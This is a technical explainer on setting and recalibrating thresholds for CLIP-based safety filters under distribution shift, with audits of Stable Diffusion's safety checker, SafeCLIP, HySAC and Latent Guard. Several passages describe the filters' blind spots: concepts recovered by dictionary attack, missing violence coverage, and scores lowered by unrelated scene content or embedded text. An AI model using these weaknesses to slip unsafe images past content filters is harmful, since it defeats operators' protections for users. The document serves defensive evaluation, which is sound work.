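# Calibrating Zero-Shot Embedding Classifiers Used as Safety Gates under Distribution Shift

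## How a similarity score becomes a safety decision

A zero-shot embedding classifier sorts images or texts by comparing them with written descriptions, without labelled examples of the task. To detect violence, for example, developers write "a photo of violence" and score each image by how close its embedding is to the phrase's. A safety gate blocks any input whose score reaches a threshold and passes the rest. Developers use such gates to check the output of image generators and to clean training datasets.

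Adding a category takes only one new sentence, but someone still has to choose the threshold using a sample of data. Distribution shift is a difference between that sample and the data the gate handles in use. It can cause a gate that worked in testing to block far more harmless material than its operator planned, or to let through far more of what it should stop. Whether a new threshold can fix this depends on how the score is produced.

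### From an image to a number

The usual starting point is CLIP, which the company OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced it, describes two networks trained together. Each is an encoder: one turns an image into an embedding (a list of numbers), the other does the same for a text. The training is contrastive. OpenAI collected 400 million images with captions from the web and ran them through the encoders in batches. In a batch of N pairs, the procedure compares every image with every caption, which gives N² similarities, of which only N belong to true pairs. It then adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score higher and mismatched pairs lower. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, set out the loss that training minimises. It has two mirrored halves, and for image *i* one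 of them is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(v_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(v_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

where v stands for image embeddings, t for caption embeddings, and the temperature τ is a learned number that controls how much small differences count.

This expression depends only on differences between cosines. Adding 0.1 to every cosine does not change its value, because the extra factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. Contrastive training therefore pushes the right caption's cosine above those of the wrong captions, but does not determine how high the cosine of a good match should be.

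Now take a photograph of a fistfight. In the version of CLIP that Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used to grade image captions, the image encoder takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, divides it into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, passes these through 12 layers and returns 512 numbers. The text encoder turns "a photo of violence" into another 512. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists,

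$$\cos(v,t)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose it comes to 0.29 and the threshold is 0.26. The gate blocks the photograph.

A cosine of 0.29 is a fairly strong match for CLIP. Hessel and colleagues generally found values between about 0 and 0.4 and never saw a negative one. The modality gap is probably part of the reason these values are so low. *Mind the Gap* (2022) showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space, that this gap exists before training, and that the contrastive objective preserves it. *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) describes the same problem in CLIP and SigLIP, a later model from Google DeepMind.

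### Three kinds of gate

A raw cosine gate compares the similarity with a fixed number, as in the fistfight example. The safety checker of the image generator Stable Diffusion works this way, with a separate threshold for each of 17 unsafe concepts. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked this out from the checker's code in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022). Newer systems still use this design. *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (2025), for example, gives a cosine threshold of 0.32 for one of the checks in its prompt filter.

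A softmax gate sets the unsafe description against competing ones. With one unsafe description (cosine c<sub>u</sub>) and one safe description (cosine c<sub>s</sub>), the score is

$$p_{\text{unsafe}}=\frac{\exp(c_u/\tau)}{\exp(c_u/\tau)+\exp(c_s/\tau)}=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(c_u-c_s)/\tau)}$$

If the fistfight photograph scores 0.29 with "a photo of violence" and 0.27 with "a photo of people playing sport", a softmax at a temperature of 0.01 gives violence a probability of 0.88. An unrelated image with cosines of 0.19 and 0.17 also gets 0.88, although a raw cosine gate with a threshold of 0.26 would let it through. The softmax compares the descriptions with each other, so it can give one a high probability even when neither fits well. The probability also depends on which other descriptions are in the list. If "a photo of a boxing match" is added and also scores 0.29, the probability of violence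 drops to 0.47, and a gate with a threshold of 0.5 lets through the fistfight photograph it previously blocked. Temperature scaling, a repair that adjusts the softmax temperature, changes these probabilities but not which description ranks first, a property that *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) relies on.

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, trained SigLIP on each image-text pair separately, without a softmax over the batch. *BiCLIP* (2026) gives SigLIP's score as the cosine times a learned scale, plus a learned bias, and notes that zero-shot users typically still apply a softmax over the candidate descriptions. The softmax cancels the bias and makes the score relative to the other candidates.

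The remaining design trains a head on frozen embeddings, so it is no longer zero-shot, but it is similar to a zero-shot classifier. Crabbé and colleagues show that a zero-shot CLIP classifier is also a linear layer on top of the image encoder, whose weights are the text embeddings divided by the temperature. A trained head learns its weights from labelled examples instead. *InGuard* (2026), a guard for text-to-image models, is a recent example that classifies prompts. It averages the text encoder's output into one vector, and a classifier trained on labelled prompts rates that vector for pornography, gore and content under intellectual-property control. InGuard blocks the prompt if the pornography or gore level reaches a threshold, which varies by image generator. Error rates for a trained head do not transfer to a zero-shot gate, but the encoder limits both. If it gives a safe and an unsafe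 image nearly the same embedding, neither kind of gate can tell them apart.

### Counting the errors

Suppose 1,000 images reach a raw cosine gate and, to keep the arithmetic simple, only three scores occur.

| Cosine with the unsafe description | Images | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 90 | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.24 | 110 | 11 | 99 | 10% |
| 0.17 | 800 | 8 | 792 | 1% |
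| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The base rate, the share of all inputs that are unsafe, is 10%. With the threshold at 0.26, the gate blocks the 90 images in the top row. It blocks 9 of the 900 safe images, a false-positive rate of 1%, and passes 19 of the 100 unsafe ones, a miss rate of 19%. These two rates are the gate's operating point. Of the 90 blocked images, 81 are unsafe, so the gate's precision, the share of blocked images that are unsafe, is 90%.

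If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.20, the gate also blocks the middle row. The miss rate falls to 8%, but the false-positive rate rises to 12% and precision falls to 46%. Moving the threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a score that ranks the images better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that ordering without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe input scores higher than a randomly drawn safe one, which adapts the definition van Dalen (2026) gives for medical risk scores in *Risk prediction for individual patients*. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ordering. The table's AUROC is 0.94, counting ties as half.

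### Calibrated probabilities and well-set thresholds

The word "calibration" covers two jobs. One is setting the threshold so that the operating point is acceptable. The other, probability calibration, concerns scores that claim to be probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with an example: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. To measure the shortfall they use the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n predictions into groups B<sub>m</sub> of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by group size:

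$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a gate's score is meant to be the probability that an input is unsafe, the calibration gap is the difference between that score and the fraction of unsafe inputs among those given that score.

The cosines in the table are poorly calibrated as probabilities. Images at 0.29 are unsafe 90% of the time and images at 0.17 only 1% of the time, so the ECE is about 0.20. An operator who wants to block at most 1% of safe images can ignore this, because a threshold of 0.26 meets that limit. Replacing the three cosines with 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01 makes every score equal the unsafe share of its row and reduces the ECE to zero. Even with these perfectly calibrated scores, the customary threshold of 0.5 misses 19% of unsafe images, which is too many for an operator who wants to miss no more than 10%. A threshold of 0.05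 meets that limit but blocks 12% of safe images.

Calibrated probabilities make it easier to choose a threshold if the operator can estimate how harmful each kind of error is. The gate minimizes expected harm by blocking an image whenever the expected harm of passing it is at least that of blocking it. If a miss is 19 times as harmful as a wrongly blocked image, the gate blocks any image whose probability of being unsafe is at least 1/(1+19), or 0.05. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) recommends this kind of rule for medical classifiers, provided the probabilities are right for the population in question.

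A useless score can also have a low ECE. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) tested seven generative vision-language models on two safety benchmarks. Unlike embedding gates, these models receive an input with a written instruction, and the score is the probability that the first word of the answer is the "unsafe" label. Weng and colleagues averaged each model's score over 15 wordings of the instruction and compared the result with a dummy that gives every input 0.403, the unsafe share in their training data. The dummy's ECE is about 0.02 on one benchmark and 0.03 on the other, compared with 0.11 and 0.16 for the models. Yet the dummy cannot rank inputs, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the models average 0.73. The same can happen with embedding gates, because ECE and AUROC use only scores and labels.

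Perfect probabilities do not guarantee a high AUROC. Van Dalen simulated 100,000 people whose risk scores matched their true risks. The AUROC was 0.67 when the risks followed a bell curve and 0.93 when most were near 0 or 1.

### When every score moves

If some change in the images raises each of the three cosines by 0.04, to 0.33, 0.28 and 0.21, no safe image overtakes an unsafe one, so AUROC stays at 0.94. But the middle score is now above the threshold of 0.26. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 12%, and the miss rate falls from 19% to 8%. Adding a constant to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that constant, so raising the threshold to 0.30 restores the old operating point exactly. A softmax gate depends only on the differences between an image's cosines with its descriptions, so it is unaffected if they all rise by the same amount, but its output can shift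 if some rise more than others.

In a threshold shift, the scores move but unsafe inputs still rank above safe ones, so a new threshold repairs the gate. In a ranking collapse, unsafe inputs no longer rank above safe ones, and no threshold helps. AUROC distinguishes the two, but computing it requires labels from the new setting.

Medical imaging offers well-documented examples. They involve trained classifiers instead of zero-shot gates, but thresholds work the same way in both. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes something close to a pure threshold shift. AUROC was 0.98 both on historical scans and in live use, yet in roughly the first two weeks the system marked 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at another for recall, above the target at both. After the team reset the thresholds, the rates fell to 6.7% and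 10%.

*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* moved a network from one collection of retinal photographs to another, and the best threshold for detecting disease that needs referral fell from 0.187 to 0.007. Resetting the grading cut-points with labels from the new collection recovered about a third of the lost agreement with the reference grades. Most of the rest was lost because the network ranked the new images less accurately, with AUROC down to 0.795. *Deep learning–assisted malaria microscopy with sensitivity-aware threshold optimization* concludes that developers should evaluate ranking, probability calibration and the choice of threshold separately.

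### What can shift

An input shift, or covariate shift, changes the mix of inputs, p(x), but not the correct label y (safe or unsafe) for any given input x. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. For a safety gate, the inputs might change from photographs to generated pictures, or to pictures with text added. The definition doesn't limit the damage to the gate's scores, which can rise, fall or no longer rank inputs correctly.

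A base-rate shift is more predictable. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift and defines it as a change in p(y) while p(x | y) stays fixed. Unsafe inputs become rarer or more common, but each class looks the same as before. The false-positive rate and miss rate at a given threshold therefore stay the same, but precision changes. If the base rate in the table falls from 10% to 1%, 10,000 images include 100 unsafe ones, of which the gate still blocks 81, and 9,900 safe ones, of which it blocks 99. Precision halves from 90% to 45%, and a score of 0.9 that was calibrated before the shift now overstates the risk by a factor of two. Godau and colleagues measured such effects on 30 medical image tasks. Calibration error grew as the class proportions moved away from those in development, and cut-offs tuned for measures such as accuracy were no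 longer the best. AUROC did not depend on the proportions, as expected from theory.

The definition of unsafe can also change. In this case, called concept shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. Suppose an operator widens its policy and 50 of the 99 safe images in the middle row become violations. The images and their scores stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.26 the gate now misses 69 of 150 unsafe images, or 46%. If the new violations have little to do with the old description, the operator has to rewrite it, because lowering the threshold will mostly block more harmless images.

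Last, the encoder can change while the inputs, the base rate and the policy stay the same. The best measurements come from text encoders. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) found that random pairs of queries have an average cosine of about 0 in one encoder and 0.69 to 0.76 in another, so a threshold of 0.55 that is selective with the first would accept the average random pair with the second. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six encoders on the same 1,379 sentence pairs. All six agreed about equally well with human rankings, yet a threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another. These percentages do not describe CLIP, which compares images with texts, but CLIP's training does not fix the level of its cosines either. Most of the disagreement came from differences in scale. After Tacheny fitted an increasing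 curve to each encoder's scores, which cannot reverse the order of two pairs, the range of precision at 0.8 across encoders rose from 29%–73% to 79%–86%. A smaller part came from differences in ranking. Depending on the two encoders compared, 8% to 15% of the combinations of two sentence pairs were in opposite orders, which no new threshold or rescaling can correct.

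## Stable Diffusion's safety checker and later concept-list filters

The image generator Stable Diffusion launched publicly in August 2022 with a safety checker that applies thresholds to raw cosine similarities. The checker compares each generated image with a fixed list of concepts and replaces the image with a black square if it is too similar to any of them. The developers published the code and the thresholds but stored the concepts only as embeddings, so outsiders had to work out which concepts the checker blocked.

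### Twenty comparisons per picture

The checker adjusts the picture's pixel values to resemble CLIP's training data, then runs the picture through the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. This version of CLIP is larger than the one in the fistfight example and returns an embedding of 768 numbers instead of 512. The checker then computes the cosine between this embedding and each of 20 stored text embeddings. Seventeen of these represent unsafe concepts, each with its own threshold. In the list that Rando and colleagues recovered, one threshold is 0.18, nine are 0.19, one is 0.20, five are 0.21 and one is 0.22. The other three text embeddings represent "special care" concepts, which all describe children and have thresholds of 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22.

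A match with a special care concept does not block a picture. It makes the other 17 tests stricter. For each unsafe concept *i*, with text embedding t<sub>i</sub> and threshold θ<sub>i</sub>, the checker computes

$$s_i=\cos(v,t_i)-\theta_i+a,\qquad a=\begin{cases}0.01 & \text{if any special care concept matches}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and blocks the picture if any of the 17 scores is above zero. Suppose a family photograph taken on a beach has a cosine of 0.185 with "explicit content", whose threshold is 0.19. The score is −0.005, and the photograph passes that test. If it also matches one of the child concepts, the score rises to 0.005 and the checker blocks it.

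All 17 thresholds fit in a band 0.04 wide, so a change of 0.01 is a quarter of the band's width. The uniform rise in the earlier worked example was as large as the whole band.

### Which way the 0.01 goes

The 2022 audit describes this adjustment in two incompatible ways. In the main text, Rando and colleagues write that a special care match lowers the 17 thresholds, which makes the filter more aggressive. But the pseudocode in their appendix sets the adjustment to 0 when a special care concept matches and to 0.01 when none does, then subtracts it from each threshold. A checker rebuilt from the appendix would therefore filter pictures of children less strictly than other images.

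The code shows that the main text is correct. In the version that Hugging Face (2023) published, the adjustment starts at 0, becomes 0.01 after a special care match, and is added to every concept score. *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter* (Boykis, 2022) quotes the same lines in November 2022, so they weren't a later correction. Bumblebee, a separate implementation that loads the original weights, also adds 0.01 to the scores, with a comment explaining that the threshold is lower for these images.

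### What the list covers

Rando and colleagues recovered the concepts with a dictionary attack, a method also used to crack hashed passwords. They ran CLIP's text encoder over common English words, lists of profanities and body parts, and the names of large Reddit forums, and looked for embeddings with a cosine similarity of 1 to the stored ones. In about a minute on a rented graphics card, the attack recovered 15 of the 17 unsafe concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two, with cosines of 0.93 and 0.95. A list later found in an unlinked repository of LAION, which publishes web-scale image datasets, confirmed the results.

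All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, not violence or gore, and the checker let violent pictures through in the auditors' trials. Changing the thresholds cannot fix this, so the operator has to add a concept for violence and then find a threshold for it.

How bad the gap looks depends on what the operator wants to block, because the same thresholds can be too loose for one definition of unsafe and too strict for another. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open red-teaming effort to find harmful outputs of image generators, used a broad definition that also covered violence and harmful stereotypes. The checker missed 60% of the images that human raters had marked unsafe. Red-teamers look for failures, so this figure does not estimate the miss rate in ordinary use. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023), which presents a method for steering image generators away from inappropriate content, used a much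 narrower definition that included exposed genitalia but excluded otherwise provocative images. The paper did not use the checker to evaluate its method, citing too many false positives, but described the checker as suitable for warning users.

Even for the sexual content it is meant to detect, the checker's score depends on the whole picture, because the embedding summarises everything in it. Unrelated content therefore lowers the picture's cosine similarity with a short description of nudity. Rando and colleagues suggest checking separate parts of the picture, or retraining the encoder to give explicit content more weight. Text in a picture can also shift the embedding, a weakness of CLIP-type encoders that the SCAM tests measure.

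### Harmless pictures that it blocks

The auditors' clearest false positive involved Donald Trump. They generated 15 harmless pictures of him jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8. When they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. With only 15 pictures, the true rate for Trump could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%, but the difference from the other names is unlikely to be due to chance. All the blocked pictures shown in the audit exceeded the threshold for the concept "nsfw" ("not safe for work"). The problem is an association in the encoder. An operator could raise the threshold until Trump's pictures passed, but this would also loosen the test for everyone else's pictures.

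Other errors are harder to explain. Some abstract images matched both a special care concept and "nude", and Boykis got a black square when she tried to generate a picture of dolphins.

Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) measured false positives on a larger scale in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. They ran the checker on three collections of photographs and counted every blocked image as an error. For comparison, they tested a trained head that uses embeddings from the same type of encoder.

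| Photographs | Number | Blocked by the checker | Blocked by the trained head |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASS (no people) | 11,685 | 1.12% | 0.01% |
| MSCOCO (people) | 11,628 | 1.24% | 2.14% |
| GCC (people, collected from the web) | 11,106 | 4.68% | 7.51% |

With the thresholds unchanged, the checker's false-positive rate was about four times as high on GCC as on the other two collections. Some of this difference may come from the data, since GCC was collected under looser rules and could contain a few images that should be blocked. The number of images blocked by the trained head varied even more, from 1 in PASS to 834 in GCC, so training on labelled examples did not make the threshold transfer better here.

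Error rates also varied between groups within GCC. The checker blocked 5.5% of images of women and 4.1% of images of men. It blocked 5.2% of images of people with lighter skin and 1.6% of images of people with darker skin, but Leu and colleagues urge caution about this difference because GCC has about eight times as many images in the lighter group. Children had the highest rate, at 9.1% of 745 images, many of which showed babies in nappies or without clothes. The special care rule may explain part of this rate, since it lowers the thresholds by 0.01 for images that resemble the child concepts. The checker also mistook sausages, bananas and doughnuts for sexual content, but the trained head did not make this error on images showing only food.

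An operator could reduce the GCC rate to 1% by raising the thresholds. The effect on the miss rate is unknown because Leu and colleagues had no suitable collection of unsafe images and chose not to assemble one, partly for ethical reasons. AUROC can't be computed without unsafe images either, so the rise on GCC could reflect a threshold shift or poorer ranking. These images are also photographs, whereas the checker is meant to screen generated images. The UnsafeBench benchmark tests it on generated images.

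### Seventeen chances to be wrong

A gate that blocks on any of 17 tests gives every safe picture 17 chances to fail. Suppose each test wrongly blocks 0.5% of safe pictures, and the tests are independent. A safe picture passes all of them with probability 0.995<sup>17</sup>, so the combined false-positive rate is

$$1-(1-0.005)^{17}\approx 0.082$$

or 8.2%, more than 16 times the rate of a single test. Checking parts of the picture separately, as the auditors suggest, would multiply the number of tests. With four parts there would be 68, and the same calculation gives 29%.

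The 17 real tests are not independent, because they all use the same image embedding and several concepts are near-synonyms, such as "nude" and "naked", whose text embeddings should lie close together. An image that scores high on one of these two will usually score high on the other. If image embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between two scores would equal the cosine between their text embeddings. CLIP's image embeddings are not spread evenly, so the cosine is only a rough guide to the correlation.

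Correlation lowers the combined rate, because the same safe pictures tend to fail several tests at once. The combined rate would be 0.5% if the 17 tests always failed on the same pictures, and 8.5% if no two tests ever failed on the same picture. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, the gate would block about 2.8% of safe pictures. The checker's false-positive rate therefore can't be calculated from the error rates of its separate tests alone, and those error rates can't be calculated from the checker's rate alone. For example, the 1.12% measured on PASS is compatible with 17 independent tests that each fail on 0.07% of pictures, and with 17 identical tests that each fail on 1.12%.

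The same correlation makes a long list less protective than it would be if the tests were independent. An unsafe picture gets through only if all 17 tests miss it. If each test independently missed half of all unsafe pictures, about one in 131,000 would get through. But if unrelated content in the scene lowers the cosine with "nude", it will probably also lower the cosine with "naked", so the tests tend to miss the same pictures.

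One cautious way to set thresholds is to divide the permitted error among the tests. An operator who will accept a 1% false-positive rate can allow each of the 17 tests 0.059%, and the total then stays within 1% whatever the correlations. But 0.059% of 10,000 safe pictures is about 6, too few to place a threshold precisely, and with correlated tests the gate ends up laxer than the operator intended. It is simpler to treat the whole checker as one score. Subtract each concept's threshold from its cosine and keep the largest result,

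$$m=\max_i\,\bigl(\cos(v,t_i)-\theta_i\bigr)$$

Apart from the special care rule, the checker blocks a picture when m is above zero. The operator can compute m for 10,000 safe pictures from the relevant setting and move the cut-off so that only 100 of them exceed it. This accounts for the correlations without the need to estimate them.

Hugging Face's code appears to let operators tighten the filter by raising the starting value of an adjustment. According to a comment beside that value, raising it gives a stronger filter but may block more benign images. However, a special care match sets the adjustment to 0.01 instead of adding 0.01 to it. If an operator raises the starting value to 0.02, thresholds fall by 0.02 for ordinary images but by only 0.01 for images that match a child concept, which reverses the purpose of the special care rule. In a second version of the function, for models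 exported to the ONNX format, the starting value directly affects only the special care tests, not the 17 concept scores. Anyone who retunes the checker should add the special care adjustment to the new starting value and test both versions.

### Where the thresholds came from

No public document appears to explain why the thresholds are 0.18 to 0.22. The closest is a short passage in natolambert's *Add safety module functionality to readme*, written for Stable Diffusion's model card, the document that accompanies a released model. It describes the checker as comparing each image with "a hand-engineered weight for each NSFW concept", which suggests that someone picked the numbers by judgement. The passage gives no sample of images, no target for either error rate and no measured result. It also refers to the "class probability" of harmful concepts, but the code compares raw cosines.

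CompVis, the research group that helped create Stable Diffusion, published a *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker*. The card's entries for training data, testing data, metrics and results read "More information needed". The developers also had little time to test the checker in use. According to Rando and colleagues, the early release to researchers had no filter until three days before the public launch.

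The reason for hiding the concepts is unclear. According to natolambert's passage, the aim was to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, but the developers told the auditors that they wanted to spare users from reading explicit words. Hiding the concepts kept other developers from seeing that violence was missing from the list. It delayed outsiders by little more than the time they needed to recover the concepts by running a dictionary through the encoder.

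An operator who inherits these thresholds therefore has no stated operating point to compare against. If the checker blocks 4.68% of safe images in a new setting, the operator cannot tell whether it has drifted from its design or is working as its developers expected.

### SafeCLIP and its threshold of 0.6

Later filters have been tested more, but the tests don't always cover the threshold. *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeCLIP, a softmax gate for images that users send to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Many of these models already use CLIP's image encoder but discard the one vector that summarises the whole image. SafeCLIP keeps that vector and compares it with descriptions of eight categories: neutral, pornography, blood, guns, insulting gestures, knives, alcohol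 and cigarettes.

Each category has five descriptions. SafeCLIP takes the first description from every category and runs a softmax over the eight cosines at a temperature of 0.01, then repeats this for the second through fifth descriptions. It averages the five sets of probabilities and flags the image if any category other than neutral averages above 0.6. Zhao and colleagues give no reason for 0.6 and report no results at other values.

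A probability of 0.6 requires only a small lead in cosine similarity. The lead must be 0.004 if only one unsafe category and the neutral one are in contention, or 0.024 if all seven other categories tie for second place. A change in the images that raises one category's cosine similarity by 0.01 relative to the others can therefore decide the outcome.

The rule can also miss an image that fits two unsafe categories. If a picture shows both a gun and a knife, and those two categories score almost the same and far above the rest, each gets a probability of about 0.5. Neither reaches 0.6, so the picture passes even though the probability of "neutral" is close to zero. This happens whenever the two cosines are within 0.004 of each other. Flagging an image when the probability of "neutral" falls below some level would avoid the problem.

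Zhao and colleagues tested SafeCLIP on 10,631 images from the six non-pornographic toxic categories, 5,600 pornographic images and a set of neutral ones. With SafeCLIP in place, the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5 refused to describe 66.9% of the toxic images (averaged over the seven categories) and 3.2% of the neutral ones. These rates are for the whole system, not the gate alone, because a flag only adds an instruction to the user's question, telling the model to check for harmful content and refuse if it finds any, and the model does not always comply. When the researchers gave LLaVA-1.5 this instruction with every image, without a gate, it refused 84.9% of toxic images and 86.7% of neutral ones, so its refusals barely depended on the image. If it refuses flagged images at about those rates, the gate must flag roughly 79% of toxic images and 3.7% of neutral ones.

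The researchers studied the number of descriptions more closely than the threshold. Average accuracy over the eight categories was 76.4% with one description each, 77.7% with two, 86.4% with five and 81.1% with ten. They compared these settings on the same test images they used to report accuracy, so the 86.4% is probably slightly too high. Some categories changed much more than the average. With the same encoder and images, going from five descriptions to ten raised accuracy on bloody images from 76.9% to 96.0% and lowered it on pornography from 98.6% to 77.9%. Changing the descriptions can alter the error rates as much as a change in the data, so a threshold set with one group of descriptions needs rechecking with another.

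Which concepts belong on the list is a question of policy. Zhao and colleagues point out that knives and alcohol can appear in harmless pictures, such as one of someone cooking. An operator who wants to flag only threatening images would count some of SafeCLIP's correct detections as false positives.

### HySAC and the average norm

HySAC, the model in *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* (2025), classifies images without a concept list. Its developers fine-tuned CLIP on safe and unsafe examples to place unsafe content farther from the origin of a curved (hyperbolic) space. HySAC scores an image by its embedding's distance from that origin (the norm) and labels it unsafe if the score exceeds a threshold. The fine-tuning means HySAC is not a zero-shot classifier, but how its developers chose the threshold is still instructive because the same rule would work, or fail, with any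 single score.

They used the average norm as the threshold, which needs no labels but makes the threshold depend on the share of unsafe images in the sample. Suppose the norms of safe images are spread symmetrically around 0.52 and those of unsafe images around 0.54. In a sample that is half unsafe, the average is 0.53, midway between the groups. In a sample that is 1% unsafe, the average is 0.5202, almost at the centre of the safe group, so the gate blocks nearly half of all safe images. Unsafe images are often common in test collections but usually rare in a real service's traffic, so an operator who recomputes the average on live data could make the gate much worse.

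The developers also tried five thresholds from 0.51 to 0.55. On NudeNet, which supplied only unsafe images for this test, the miss rate was 0% at 0.51, 0.5% at 0.52, 10.8% at 0.53 and 40.4% at 0.54. Raising the threshold from 0.53 to 0.54 nearly quadrupled the misses.

They ran the same test on 442 images, made up of 237 safe photographs without people and 205 pictures of nudity, violence or firearms. Accuracy peaked at 78.5% at a threshold of 0.53, with a reported false-positive rate of 16.5% and a reported miss rate of 6.8%. At 0.51, the reported false-positive rate is 53.6%, which equals the share of safe images in the set (237 of 442). This suggests that the developers divided the errors by all the images instead of only the safe ones, and that a threshold of 0.51 blocked every safe image. However, the reported accuracies are not consistent with either calculation. The sweep is good evidence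 that the results are sensitive to small changes in the threshold, but weak evidence for any particular operating point. Because the safe photographs contained no people, they were also probably easier to tell from nudity than ordinary holiday pictures would be.

### Latent Guard and the threshold tuned twice

Of the three later filters, Latent Guard (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) has the best-documented threshold. It checks the prompt before any image is generated, using a small trained layer on top of CLIP's frozen text encoder. For each concept on a list, the layer gives more weight to the words in the prompt that bear on that concept. Latent Guard then measures the cosine distance between the prompt and the concept, and blocks the prompt if any concept is closer than the threshold. Because the layer is trained, Latent Guard is not a zero-shot classifier, but an operator can add or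 remove concepts without retraining it.

Its main list has 578 concepts, which makes the problem of multiple tests much worse. If each test wrongly blocked 0.5% of safe prompts and the tests were independent, the filter would block 94% of all safe prompts. Liu and colleagues avoided this by tuning one threshold for the complete decision on validation prompts written by a language model. Accuracy was 86.8% on test prompts that named a listed concept outright. With the same threshold and a different list of 145 concepts that were not used to train the layer, accuracy was 86.7%, although the validation data also included prompts for those concepts.

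That result is encouraging, but an operator who extends the list still has to recheck the threshold. A prompt is flagged if it falls within the threshold of any concept, so adding concepts without changing the threshold can only raise the false-positive rate or leave it the same. Shortening the list reduced accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion, an existing set of safe and unsafe prompts, from 79.4% with the full list to 60.0% with half of it and 54.8% with a tenth.

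Liu and colleagues then tested the filter on prompts from other sources, retuning the threshold on each dataset. Accuracy was 79.4% on Unsafe Diffusion and 70.1% on a set called I2P++, but these figures don't measure how the filter would perform if an operator kept the old threshold. AUROC shows the change more clearly because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It fell from 0.985 on the original prompts that named a concept to 0.873 on Unsafe Diffusion and 0.749 on I2P++, so much of the loss comes from the score ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones less reliably.

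Liu and colleagues also tested CLIP's text encoder without the trained layer, as a zero-shot embedding gate for text. Its AUROC was a mediocre 0.697 on the original prompts, 0.587 when synonyms replaced the listed words, and 0.299 on I2P++. An AUROC of 0.299 means that in about 70% of pairs of one safe and one unsafe prompt, the safe prompt scored as more similar to a forbidden concept. The score may have reflected the style of the text more than its content, because the unsafe half of I2P++ consists of prompts for image generators and the safe half consists of captions for ordinary photographs. Even with a threshold tuned on I2P++ itself, the encoder classified only 52.6% of the prompts correctly.

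## What calibration studies of CLIP found

SafeCLIP flags an image when a softmax output passes 0.6, as if that output were a probability. Since 2021, several research groups have tested whether CLIP's softmax outputs can be read as probabilities. Almost all of their tests used object recognition, in which the model picks the right name for a photograph from a list of 10 to 1,000. The results help an operator choose a temperature, but the low error figures don't apply to a safety gate.

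### From cosines to probabilities

Suppose an operator writes K descriptions, and an image has cosines c<sub>1</sub> to c<sub>K</sub> with them. The softmax gives description *k* the probability

$$p_k=\frac{\exp(c_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(c_j/\tau)}$$

Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, give the standard setting for CLIP: multiply each cosine by 100, which is the same as a temperature τ of 0.01. Dividing one probability by another removes the denominator and leaves

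$$\frac{p_a}{p_b}=\exp\!\left(\frac{c_a-c_b}{\tau}\right)$$

At this temperature, each 0.01 difference in cosine similarity multiplies the odds between two descriptions by about 2.7. If there are only two descriptions and the unsafe one scores 0.01 higher, its odds are 2.7 to 1, a probability of 0.73. If it scores 0.03 higher, its odds are 20 to 1, a probability of 0.95.

In the earlier boxing-match example, adding a safe description lowered the probability of violence. Adding an unsafe synonym can also lower it. If the unsafe description's cosine is 0.03 higher than the safe one's, it gets a probability of 0.95, but adding a synonym with the same cosine leaves each of the two with 0.49. Summing the unsafe probabilities gives 0.98, but the synonym then makes the gate stricter for every image. Duplicating a description changes the sum as much as raising its cosine by 0.01 × ln 2, or about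 0.007.

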